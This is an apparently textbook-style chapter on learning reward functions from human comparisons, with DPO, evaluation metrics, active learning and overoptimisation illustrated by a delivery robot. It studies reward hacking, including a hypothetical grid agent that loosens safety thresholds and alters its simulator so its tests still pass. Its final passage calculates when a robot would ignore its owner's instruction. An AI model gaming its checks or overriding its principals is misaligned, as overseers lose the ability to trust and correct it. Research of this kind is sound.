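The noisy comparisons in the table follow the Bradley–Terry formula. They identify more about the utility function than error-free comparisons do because, as before, the frequency of mistakes shows how strong each preference is. Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage depends heavily on the precise form of the noise and on seeing each pair repeatedly. Real preference datasets don't meet these conditions, since they have only one judgement for most pairs and their error distribution is unknown.

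Potential shaping changes when rewards arrive without changing how whole histories compare in value. It assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the agent's discount factor. For the robot that waits in its depot and sometimes gets a parcel to the customer's gate, suppose γ is 0.99 and Φ is 10 at the gate and 0 elsewhere. Shaping gives the robot 9.9 for arriving at the gate, then subtracts 0.1 for each minute it stands there and 10 when it moves on to hand over the parcel. After discounting, these always add up to zero. Comparisons of whole days therefore can't reveal the change, but this is harmless because shaping never changes which behaviour is best. The earlier mistake was harmful because the learner gave the robot a point for every minute at the gate and never subtracted those points.

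One can treat each word a language model writes as a step. For the same reason as before, comparisons of whole responses then can't show which sentence led to the score.

The per-prompt offsets are also a form of shaping, which lowers the value of every history by Φ of its starting state. If people compare histories that start in different states, Φ must be the same at all of those states, or shaping would change the comparisons. A chatbot's starting state is the prompt, so when people only compare responses to the same prompt, Φ can take a different value for each prompt.

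Most of these ambiguities are harmless as long as the agent stays in the environment where the learner collected the data. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because they reveal only the order of preferences, which isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain. The problem is more serious in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues note that if the agent can reach very different states there, the learned rewards depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, and nothing can be guaranteed.

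Even a small change in the environment can make the robot choose wrongly if the data only show how good each action is on average. Suppose the designer learns that climbing the stairs is worth 4.8 points and turning back is worth 4, on a staircase where the robot succeeds 60% of the time. These values fit a success worth 6 and a broken pot worth 3, since 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.8, but they also fit a success worth 0 and a broken pot worth 12. On a safer staircase with a 90% chance of success, climbing is worth 5.7 under the first pair but only 1.2 under the second, so a robot that learned the second pair would turn back. Comparing finished days avoids this problem because the owner judges success and failure separately, but it doesn't help with outcomes that never occurred in the old environment.

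### Scores for unfamiliar text

A reward model mostly scores responses that nobody has compared. Ouyang and colleagues tested one form of generalisation by dividing their contractors into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 72.4% on the contractors used for training to 69.6% on the fifth group. This is good evidence that the models had learned more than the habits of particular contractors. It is weaker evidence that they generalise to unfamiliar text, because the fifth group judged the same sort of responses to the same sort of prompts. The results also describe 6-billion-parameter reward models from 2022, and later ones may do better or worse.

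Training changes the responses. Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, using answers simulated from the true reward instead of human ones. The reward network learned only part of the true reward, and agents that maximised this part sometimes behaved strangely. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same rally going endlessly. Not losing the ball was presumably a good sign in the early games that the network had learned from, but those comparisons didn't cover games in which the agent could return every shot.

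The solution was to keep collecting comparisons of the agent's current behaviour, so that the network got corrections where it needed them. InstructGPT's procedure also allows developers to repeat steps 2 and 3 with responses from the latest model, though in practice most of its comparisons came from models trained only to imitate human demonstrations. The robot's owner could likewise rank a few new days each month. The ability to add new comparisons is probably RLHF's greatest advantage over a fixed list, but it only helps with behaviour that people have seen and can judge. If a rare response first appears after the last round of comparisons, nobody corrects the score the network gives it.

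Accuracy on pairs also doesn't show whether the scores are right for the few responses that training will favour most. Errors there are a particular worry because training reinforces high-scoring responses whether or not their scores are correct. Assmus and colleagues list changes in the data, overfitting and the lack of a ground truth among the difficulties with reward models, and recommend treating the models as semi-quantitative tools.

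### Direct preference optimisation

Since the reward model causes so much trouble, it is tempting to leave it out, as DPO does. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, starts from the same goal as RLHF, which is to maximise reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to each response. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, this goal has an exact solution:

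π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives response y to prompt x, π_ref is the same for the reference model, and τ is the strength of the penalty. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = τ log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + τ log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response, which is hopeless. But the last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. It is a per-prompt offset, and DPO works because comparisons within a prompt don't depend on it. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that involves only the probabilities of the two responses:

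−log σ(τ log[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − τ log[π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)]).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the language model as its own reward model. A response's score is the logarithm of how much more likely training has made that response. This avoids reinforcement learning and the need to train a separate reward network, but it adds no information about what people want. In Gölz and colleagues' analysis, DPO is equivalent to RLHF and has exactly the same distortion.

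The problem of unranked states also survives. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which the reference model gives with equal probability. People have only compared A with B, and preferred A. With τ = 0.5, both of these trained models make A better than B by 1 and have the same loss:

| Response | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 79% | 9% |
| B | 11% | 1% |
| C | 10% | 90% |

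The first model implies that C is the worst of the three, and the second implies that it is the best. The loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so the comparison can't distinguish the two models. Which one training produces depends on the network, its starting point and how it is optimised. In ordinary RLHF, a developer could check the reward model's score for C before using that model to train the language model. DPO has no separate reward model, so the same training that sets C's implied reward also sets how likely the language model is to produce C.

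DPO also can't use comparisons between different prompts, which would connect their zero points, because the two Z terms would no longer cancel. Assmus and colleagues note that methods of this kind need both options to start from the same state, and they propose an alternative for stretches of behaviour that start in different states. Their method asks several judges about each pair and applies the inverse logistic function to the share who prefer the first option. It needs no separate reward model, but it still derives the strength of each preference from the assumed shape of people's errors, and that strength is infinite if all the judges agree.

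## Testing the reconstruction and choosing the next question

A perfect fit to the owner's list is weak evidence that a utility function is right, since p − w·b fits the list for every w between 1 and 2. Before the robot acts on a fitted function, the designer should check the function's predictions against new answers, check the sizes of its gaps separately, and find where equally well-fitting functions disagree with it. The results also help the designer decide what to ask the owner next.

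### Held-out comparisons, familiar and unfamiliar

The basic test is to fit the function without some of the owner's answers and count how many of those answers it predicts. With a ranking, the designer has to hold out whole states. Holding out only the comparison of (3,0) with (3,1) would test nothing, because the list also puts (2,0) between them, and the two comparisons with (2,0) already imply the held-out one.

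Holding out each of the five states in turn gives 20 predictions. Any w that fits the other four states gets 18 of these predictions right. The other two compare (3,1) with (1,0), once with each state held out. No other comparison in the list requires w to be below 2, so if the owner ranked those two states wrongly, the rest of the list would not show the mistake.

All five ranked states have at least one parcel and at most one breakage. The only unranked state that also meets both conditions is (1,1), and any utility function that increases with parcels and decreases with breakages puts it below all five. The other six states have no parcels or two breakages, and the designer should report results for them separately. For the owner who expects a formal complaint, the first breakage offsets 1.5 parcels and the second offsets 5. If the designer has settled on w = 1.4 for each breakage and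 the owner then compares every pair of states, the results are as follows.

| Comparisons | Predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Between two familiar states | 15 of 15 |
| Involving at least one unfamiliar state | 47 of 51 |
| Between a day with two breakages and a day with fewer | 28 of 32 |
| All | 62 of 66 |

The overall score is 94%, but all four mistakes overrate a day with two breakages.

Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and tested them on both held-out MultiPref comparisons and unfamiliar data from RewardBench 2. Their Bradley–Terry model did better on the MultiPref comparisons after two passes through the training data, but better on RewardBench 2 after three, so a designer's choice of test would have changed when they stopped training. The gains on RewardBench 2 from the third pass were mostly in a category that measures whether responses stick to the prompt.

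Each unfamiliar kind of state also needs a reasonable number of questions, because thirty correct predictions in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 10%.

Even a large test can miss the errors that matter most. Suppose one reachable state in a thousand is terrible, but the learned function rates all such states above every other state. A random comparison includes a terrible state about 0.2% of the time, so the function could predict 99.8% of comparisons correctly. A test of 500 random comparisons would have a 37% chance of including no terrible states. An agent that could reach every state and maximised the learned utility would always choose a terrible one. The designer should therefore also ask the owner to compare the states with the highest predicted utility with states known to be good. This works only if the owner can see what is wrong with the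 terrible states.

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues (2021), in *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities*, point out that mistaking a stop sign for something else is worse than misclassifying a postbox. If two fitted functions each get one held-out question wrong, the designer can ask the owner which mistake is worse. Bhatia and colleagues study questions like this, in which a person compares the total utility of decisions across k situations. Apart from the error due to limited data, their bound on the loss from choosing the wrong decision rule shrinks in proportion to 1/k. The questions get harder to answer as k grows, so a designer would probably keep k small.

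### Testing strength separately from order

A function can predict every comparison between certain states and still give the robot bad advice about the staircase. Kaufmann and colleagues designed the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC) to measure how well a model has learned the sizes of the gaps. If X and X′ are two states drawn independently, u is the true utility function and û is the learned one, then

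PDC = Corr(|u(X) − u(X′)|, |û(X) − û(X′)|).

Corr is the ordinary correlation coefficient. A PDC of 1 means the learned gaps are a perfect increasing linear function of the true ones, and 0 means the two are uncorrelated. Changing the zero point or unit of either utility function doesn't affect the PDC.

Suppose the true utilities of the five ranked states are 10, 9, 2, 1 and 0, and the learned ones are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Over the ten pairs of states, the true gaps average 5.6 and the learned gaps average 2. Multiplying each pair's two deviations from these averages and adding the products gives 28. The squared deviations sum to 132.4 for the true gaps and 10 for the learned ones, so the PDC is 28/√(132.4 × 10), or about 0.77. Here is the same calculation for some other learned functions.

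| Learned utilities, in the owner's order | Pairs in the right order | PDC |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 18, 4, 2, 0 | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 10 of 10 | 0.77 |
| 10, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 10 of 10 | 0.49 |
| 0, 1, 8, 9, 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 |

The bottom row gets every comparison wrong and still scores 1, because the absolute values don't show which state is better. Kaufmann and colleagues intended this and recommend using the PDC alongside accuracy.

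The 0.77 is more of a problem. Those utilities only count how many states are ranked lower, so they contain no information about strength of preference. They score well because states far apart in a ranking tend to be far apart in utility too. Kaufmann and colleagues give 0 as the baseline for a model that has learned nothing about distances, even if it gets the order right. That is correct if the learned gaps are unrelated to the true ones, but a correct ranking usually makes them related. The designer should also calculate the PDC for evenly spaced utilities and check whether the learned function scores higher.

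The main limitation is that true utilities are rarely known. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a Bradley–Terry model on a whole dataset and using its utilities as the truth when judging models trained on smaller parts of the data. This shows how efficiently a method recovers what Bradley–Terry learns from the full dataset. If the full-data model penalizes an obvious spelling mistake as heavily as dangerous medical advice, a model that does the same will score well. For the robot, the designer can instead measure a few utilities with standard gambles and leave those answers out of the fitting data. The PDC is then only as reliable as the owner's answers about gambles. Because it is an average over pairs, it can also miss a badly wrong utility for a rare state.

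### Where equally good fits disagree

The designer can find some weaknesses without new answers by fitting several functions that match the existing answers equally well and listing the pairs they order differently. The functions with w = 1.1, 1.4 and 1.9 order only one pair differently, (3,2) and (0,0). A posterior distribution also gives the probability of each ordering. Under the normal priors, (3,2) has a 61% probability of being better, which is the probability that w is below 1.5.

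Agreement is weaker evidence, because the functions may share a mistake. Every function of the form p − w·b subtracts the same amount for each breakage, so comparing any number of them would not reveal that the second breakage leads to a complaint. The designer should include functions that make different assumptions. If the functions count all parcels equally but can subtract any amount for the second breakage, the fits disagree about nine pairs, each of which includes a day with two breakages.

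For reward models, designers can train several networks from different random starting points and look for comparisons on which they disagree. Networks that share pretraining and data may still make the same mistakes. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), a stronger language model judges the comparisons that the reward model is uncertain about during RLHF, and its verdicts immediately affect training. This can't help when the reward model is confidently wrong, because the judge isn't consulted.

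### Splitting the remaining possibilities

Choosing questions based on earlier answers is called active learning. If the owner makes no mistakes, the best next question is the one that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly. For the robot under p − w·b, that question is whether (3,2) is better than (0,0). Preferring (3,2) means w is between 1 and 1.5, and preferring (0,0) means it is between 1.5 and 2, so the two answers are equally likely if every w between 1 and 2 is equally likely. A designer asking about the 56 pairs outside the list in random order would need 28.5 questions on average to reach this one.

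After that, only questions about gambles can narrow the range of w further. If w is below 1.5 and the owner judges gambles by expected value, asking whether the robot should climb the stairs when it has a 20% chance of success splits the range again, at 1.25. Seven questions in all, including the one about (0,0), narrow the range to a width of less than 0.01.

Features can save many questions when there are more states. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) studies objects with d known features, ranked by their distance from an unknown ideal point. This includes rankings by a weighted sum of the features, for which the ideal point is very far away. The number of possible rankings of n objects then grows like n^(2d), far more slowly than n!. With 100 objects and two features, about 12 million rankings are possible, so at least 24 questions are needed in the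 worst case. Sorting without the features can take up to 573 questions.

The algorithm adds the objects in random order and goes through the possible comparisons between each new object and those already placed. It asks about a pair only if the features and earlier answers don't already determine the answer. When k objects are in place, the chance that it must ask about a given pair is roughly proportional to 1/k². There are k such pairs, so the expected number of questions for the new object is roughly proportional to 1/k, and the average total over all objects is proportional to d log n. In simulations with 100 objects and no mistakes in the answers, the algorithm never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum number of questions.

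Choosing the questions at random in advance is far less efficient. To identify a ranking, the designer needs the answers to at least d particular comparisons that no other questions can replace. With two features, the designer has to ask about roughly 71% of all pairs to have even a 50% chance of including all the necessary ones.

The savings were smaller on real data. Jamieson and Nowak used people's judgements of how similar 100 audio signals were. Because people make mistakes, and may repeat the same mistake if asked again, this version of the algorithm settled each open question by a vote among related comparisons. It used 14.5% of all pairs with two features and 18.5% with three. The resulting rankings disagreed with people's judgements on 31% and 29% of pairs, compared with 23% and 21% for features fitted to all the data. Even 14.5% is about 700 comparisons. Sorting would need fewer,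 but it lacks the partial protection against mistakes that the extra questions provided.

Random questions may also never reveal the weights. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* gives the example of questions in which one state is always better on every feature, so the answers are the same whatever the weights are. If the designer chooses the questions and the human answers without mistakes, the designer can find m weights to within ε by halving the possible range along one dimension at a time. This takes a number of questions proportional to m log(√m/ε), and making the estimate ten times more precise takes only three or four more halvings per dimension. However, the designer must be able to construct the required states, which can be impossible when a feature has no intermediate values, such as whether a vase is broken.

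### Questions people can answer

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) generated pairs of driving manoeuvres, choosing each pair to remove as much of the remaining volume of hypotheses as possible. In simulated driving, this method learned the reward faster than methods that did not choose or construct their questions this way. However, splitting the hypotheses evenly can produce questions that are too hard to answer.

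Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in that goal. Suppose a robot shows someone two identical manoeuvres. Whatever the person wants, they choose each with probability 50%, so the answer halves the weight of every hypothesis. By the volume removal measure, this removes half the volume, although the relative likelihoods of the hypotheses haven't changed. A question with identical options is optimal by this measure. The method had worked in practice because the computer usually found a different question that was only locally optimal.

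Their replacement is expected information gain. For a question Q with answer q and unknown weights ω, it is

H(q | Q) − E[H(q | ω, Q)],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and E is the average over the possible weights. The left-hand term is how uncertain the robot is about the answer, and the right-hand term is how uncertain the person would be when giving it. For the robot, suppose w is equally likely to be above or below 1.5.

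| Question | Robot's uncertainty | Owner's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,0) or (2,1)? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two identical days | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (3,2) or (0,0)?, if the owner is always right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (3,2) or (0,0)?, if the owner is right 75% of the time | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

Bıyık and colleagues also describe a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal leads it to ask the person to compare 4.9 and 5.1, which nobody can tell apart. Comparing 2 and 8 would split the range at the same point. If the person's ideal speed is 7 and their utility falls by 1 for each metre per second away from it, Bradley–Terry gives them a 55% chance of choosing correctly between 4.9 and 5.1, and a 98% chance between 2 and 8.

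In user studies, 15 people worked with simulations and 12 with a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which method had produced them. Participants found the information-gain questions easier, and those in the simulations preferred the behaviour learned from these questions.

Bıyık and colleagues also give a stopping rule: ask another question only if its expected information justifies the burden of asking it. Applying the rule requires deciding how much burden one bit of information justifies, and some bits are useless to the robot. If it never meets a staircase, narrowing the range for w from 0.1 to 0.01 doesn't change its behavior. The software library *APReL* (2021) includes an alternative by Wilde, Kulić and Smith that chooses questions by regret, which measures how badly the robot would do if it acted on one set of weights when another was correct.

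Recent work applies active learning to language models. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) introduce Swiss InfoGain, which chooses pairs of responses by combining the pairing system of Swiss chess tournaments with an estimate of how informative each comparison would be. It beat the alternatives they tested when there were few annotations. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) introduces two methods for choosing pairs and reports strong results from fewer annotations across several tasks and training algorithms. It builds on earlier work that pairs a large model with a small one from the same family to get clearly contrasting responses.

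*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) instead favours pairs with nearly equal estimated rewards, because their order is the most uncertain, and gives a problem-dependent guarantee on the number of labels. This can be compatible with asking easy questions, because the person may easily choose between states that the model scores almost equally. For example, a model that omits fire exits may give two days equal scores when any owner would immediately prefer one. If the person is nearly indifferent too, the answer matters little.

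Whichever rule designers use to choose comparisons, they need a separate test set. Active learning selects unusual comparisons, so accuracy on them is a poor estimate of accuracy on ordinary ones.

### A question that could refute the formula

The question about (3,2) and (0,0) halves the range of w only if both breakages lower utility by the same amount. If the second may lower it by a different amount, the designer should first test that assumption, for example by asking whether (3,2) is better than (1,0). Under the formula, (3,2) is worth 3 − 2w, which is below 1, the value of (1,0), for every w that fits the list. If the owner prefers (3,2), no w can fit all their answers, and the linear model is wrong. The owner might hardly mind a second breakage, for example, because they already have to fill in an insurance claim after the first.

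A reply of (1,0) would be much less informative, because the owner who faces a formal complaint after the second breakage would also choose (1,0), and the formula is badly wrong for them. If each parcel is worth 1 but the second breakage can reduce utility by any positive amount, the order within each of the nine pairs remains undecided. The designer can then compare possible questions by how many of these pairs each answer would settle, including the pair in the question.

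| Question | Settled if the answer fits the formula | Settled if it refutes the formula |
|---|---|---|
| (3,2) or (1,0)? | 2 | 9 |
| (3,2) or (2,1)? | 5 | 7 |
| (3,2) or (1,1)? | 3 | 8 |
| (3,2) or (0,0)? | 4 for (3,2), 6 for (0,0) | Neither answer can refute it |

The best first question is probably whether (3,2) is better than (2,1), since it settles at least five pairs. Preferring (3,2) would mean that one parcel outweighs the second breakage, which the formula rules out. The designer can then ask whether (3,2) is better than (1,1). Preferring (1,1) would mean that the second breakage outweighs two parcels, which the formula also rules out. If both answers fit the formula, only (3,2) against (0,0) remains undecided. The formula leaves the same pair undecided, but the designer gets there without assuming that both breakages are equally bad.

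A refuting answer could be a slip, so the designer should repeat the question on another day before giving up the formula. These questions also do not test whether the first parcel is worth as much as the others, which matters for the robot with the sticking wheel. The designer can test this by asking whether (2,1) is better than (0,0). Every w that fits the list ranks (2,1) higher, so an owner who would rather the robot stayed in its dock refutes the formula with one answer.

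## Acting on a reconstructed utility function

Suppose the formula p − 1.5b has passed every test the designer could think of. The manufacturer then releases an update that gives the robot a fast mode, in which it delivers ten parcels and breaks two objects a day. The formula gives this day, (10,2), a score of 10 − 3 = 7, while the best day the owner ranked, (3,0), scores 3. A robot that maximises the formula will use fast mode every day.

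Suppose the owner counts a second breakage as a further loss of 20. The true utility of (10,2) is then 7 − 20 = −13, far worse than leaving the robot in its dock. The owner's original ranking would be the same, because none of the five ranked days has two breakages. Trying other values of w would not have revealed the problem either, since every w between 1 and 2 gives (10,2) a score between 6 and 8.

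The mistake was there before the update, but it did little harm. With at most three parcels, a day with two breakages never scored above a day in the dock, so the robot had no reason to choose such a day until it had the fast mode.

### Why maximising finds the errors

A state can have a high estimated utility because it is good or because the learner has overestimated it, and an agent that maximises the estimate selects for both. Suppose an agent can choose between many equally good plans, and the estimate for each has an independent error from a standard normal distribution. The errors average about zero across all the plans, but the agent picks the plan with the largest error, so it almost certainly overestimates the utility of the plan it picks.

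| Number of plans | Average overestimate of the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

A more capable agent has more plans to choose from, so the same learned function misleads it more.

Maximising is still useful despite errors like these. If the true utilities vary as much as the errors do, the best-looking of 1,000 plans appears about 4.6 better than average and is actually about 2.3 better. Rare, large overestimates are a more serious problem because a capable agent will choose the overestimated plans first, as it will the terrible states that a test of random comparisons can miss.

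Average error can be small despite these mistakes, just as overall accuracy can be high. Suppose fast-mode days make up one in 10,000 of the days in the designer's data, and the formula is off by 20 on those days and exactly right on the rest. Its average error is 20/10,000 = 0.002. The robot still uses fast mode every day, and every day turns out 16 worse than (3,0). If fast-mode days were rarer in the data, the average error would be even smaller, but the loss would be the same.

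Fluri and colleagues (2025) study this combination of low training error and high regret. According to Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, they use normalised regret, which is

(best possible value − value achieved) / (best possible value − worst possible value).

If (3,0) and (10,2) are the robot's only options, its normalised regret is 16/16 = 1, the highest possible.

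A low enough average error limits how much the robot can lose. If every available state makes up at least a share q of the data, and the average absolute error is ε, a robot that can choose its final state with certainty loses at most ε/q. If q is one in 10,000, an average error below 0.0001 guarantees a loss below 1. If an available state never appears in the data, such as a fast-mode day missing from the owner's list, q is zero and there is no guarantee.

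Regret also doesn't show whether the robot did any harm, because a robot that delivers two parcels when it could have delivered three has regret too. Marklund and colleagues therefore propose two other reference points. The baseline value is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is what a history unrelated to human preferences would be worth. In the game Minecraft, for instance, this could be a world of randomly placed blocks where the player had spent months building a city. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

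V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

Suppose the owner's baseline is 0, and a house with its contents rearranged at random is worth −1,000. A value of −13 is then catastrophic to degree 0.013. The fast mode is harmful, but by this measure it is far from catastrophic.

### Overoptimisation in trained models

RLHF researchers call this effect reward overoptimisation. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it by replacing the human annotators with a fixed "gold" reward model, which gave them a true reward to check against. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences and then optimised language models against the proxies. The gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and its starting point, then stalled or fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that their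 analysis also showed that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, but that each round helps less than the last.

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clear law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the policy's divergence is at most K and the learner has M comparisons, the expected gain over the starting policy is at most

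σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the learner knows nothing about the rest, so it can't do better than pick the best relevant response among those it has seen. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly with their number. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37%.

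To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them into 300,000 comparisons. Then, for each of 128 new prompts, they picked the response that the proxy scored highest out of N. They repeated this for various N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gain in gold reward across those values. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak as the data grew, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

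The evidence for very slow growth is strong, but the exact formula is less certain. A curve based on log M explained 99.0% of the variation and fit slightly better than √log M for the smallest proxy when the labels were noisy. The comparisons came from a model, and the main experiments selected among existing responses without training a policy. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and policy training to future work.

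Other recent results show what a model learns to exploit. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's proxy reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

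Problems can appear even when the average isn't falling. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robot policies on visual rewards and measured the results using the simulator's record of what happened. Task success rose while one kind of failure became more common. A designer who tracked only the success rate would have seen steady improvement, just as the owner would if they counted only parcels.

### How much information a safe objective needs

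The owner's list contains very little information. There are 120 ways to order five states, so the list gives the robot at most log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how many bits a learned reward function needs before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. Under their assumptions, the answer is at least

(1/a) × D.

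Here, a is the highest chance that such an agent could bring about any one chosen outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin flips. The first comes up heads with a probability equal to the lowest acceptable value, and the second with a probability roughly equal to the value an agent achieves by maximising an arbitrary reward function. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the designer must then provide at least 2.3 million bits, and a comparison between two outcomes provides at most one bit.

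The first factor is large because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. The reward function has to correctly rank the top outcomes among whichever ones turn out to be available. Identifying one good outcome isn't enough if the agent probably can't reach it.

In this model, incompetent agents are safe. A humanoid robot with a randomly initialised neural network would fall over. Marklund and colleagues contrast this with a capable coding agent that looks after an electricity grid and has a reward function based on outages and simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes.

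The theorem's most questionable assumption is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about the others. The robot's formula assumes nearly the opposite, since a single w determines the utility of every day. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known groups with equal rewards, and argue that the number of bits could still be enormous. But their argument uses a special case in which all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable. If a group is broad, an agent may nearly always be able to reach some member of it. For example, the robot can nearly always reach "a day with nothing broken" by staying in its dock. The factor 1/a is then close to 1, and the theorem requires only a few bits. How worrying the result is therefore depends on how well human preferences generalise across the outcomes that a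 powerful agent could cause, which the theorem doesn't establish.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

The usual precaution is RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model. As in the derivation of DPO, the policy that results from a penalty of strength τ multiplies each option's starting probability by e^(estimated utility/τ), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the robot initially uses fast mode on 1% of days and otherwise ends the day in (3,0).

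| Penalty τ | Days in fast mode | Estimated average utility | True average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 1% | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 3% | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 36% | 4.4 | −2.7 |
| 0.5 | 97% | 6.9 | −12.5 |

A strong penalty keeps the damage small. If the robot had never used fast mode, it wouldn't start under any positive penalty, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. But the penalty applies to unfamiliar behaviour whether or not it is good. If the owner didn't mind a second breakage more than the first, fast mode really would be worth 7 a day, but a robot with τ = 4 would average only 3.1.

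Some optimisation can still be better than none. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer can provide, there is a reward function and a level of optimisation that beat the best uninformed policy, as long as some of the best uninformed policies are sometimes better than others. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, doesn't show how to find the right level. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the divergence grow in proportion to log(pM). Allowing less divergence leaves useful data unused, while allowing more risks overoptimisation.

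The size of the divergence is also an imperfect measure of danger. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on a set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33% between training steps 15 and 45, although the logged divergence was still below 0.01. A small change in a model's probabilities can change an answer if it affects the few words that decide it.

Stopping early has similar drawbacks. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) warns that it may end training before the model has learned enough, and *PIRA* (2025) notes that methods that limit divergence often leave some of the model's potential unused.

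### Pessimism

The designer could instead fit several utility functions and have the robot choose the option whose worst score across them is highest. With w = 1.1, 1.5 and 1.9, this doesn't help, because the worst score for fast mode is still 6.2. Like checking whether the fits disagree, this method needs a set that includes functions that treat the second breakage differently. If one of them subtracts a further 20, the worst score for fast mode is about −13, and the robot chooses (3,0).

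Pessimism also depends on each utility function's zero point, which is arbitrary. If the designer adds 20 to every utility in the second of two fitted functions, that function still represents the same preferences, but the robot's decision changes.

| | (3,0) | (10,2) | Pessimistic choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 3 | 7 | |
| Second function | 3 | −13 | |
| Worst of the two | 3 | −13 | (3,0) |
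| Second function plus 20 | 23 | 7 | |
| Worst of the first and the shifted second | 3 | 7 | (10,2) |

The designer can solve this by measuring each option against a familiar one. The fast mode is 4 better than (3,0) under the first function and 16 worse under the second, whatever constant the designer adds. The functions also need matching units, which the designer can set, for example, by giving the third parcel on a day without breakages a value of 1 in each.

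The main drawback of pessimism is that it can rule out almost everything new. The owner's list places no limit on how bad a second breakage could be. If the designer includes every function that fits the list and respects the usual rule about parcels and breakages, the worst score for any day with two breakages is minus infinity, however many parcels the robot delivers. The designer therefore has to decide which functions are plausible, and that decision determines how cautious the robot is.

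Pessimism has some theoretical support. Aouad and colleagues cite a result by Zhu and colleagues (2023) that a policy trained on the ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds, provided the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. For language models, designers can combine several reward models. *PIRA* says this provides partial robustness, and *GRPO-Guard* notes that it takes much more computing power.

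### Asking the human

A robot that keeps a probability distribution over utility functions can calculate when a question is worth asking. Let q be the probability that a second breakage lowers utility by a further 20. Using fast mode without asking has an expected utility of 7 − 20q, so it is better than (3,0) if q is below 20%. If the robot asks first and the owner always answers correctly, it gets 7 when fast mode is acceptable and 3 when it isn't, for an average of 7 − 4q. With q = 10%, the expected utility is 5 without asking and 6.6 with asking, so the robot should ask unless the question itself lowers the owner's utility by more than 1.6.

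If q is zero, asking has no value. A robot that treats w = 1.5 as certain therefore never asks, and neither does one that is uncertain about w but sure that both breakages are equally bad.

Human mistakes make deference harder to justify. Suppose the owner answers correctly only 75% of the time and tells the robot not to use fast mode. If q was 10%, this answer raises it to 25%. Fast mode is then worth 2, and the robot obeys. If q was 5%, the answer raises it to only 14%. Fast mode is still worth 4.3, so the robot expects to do better by ignoring its owner.

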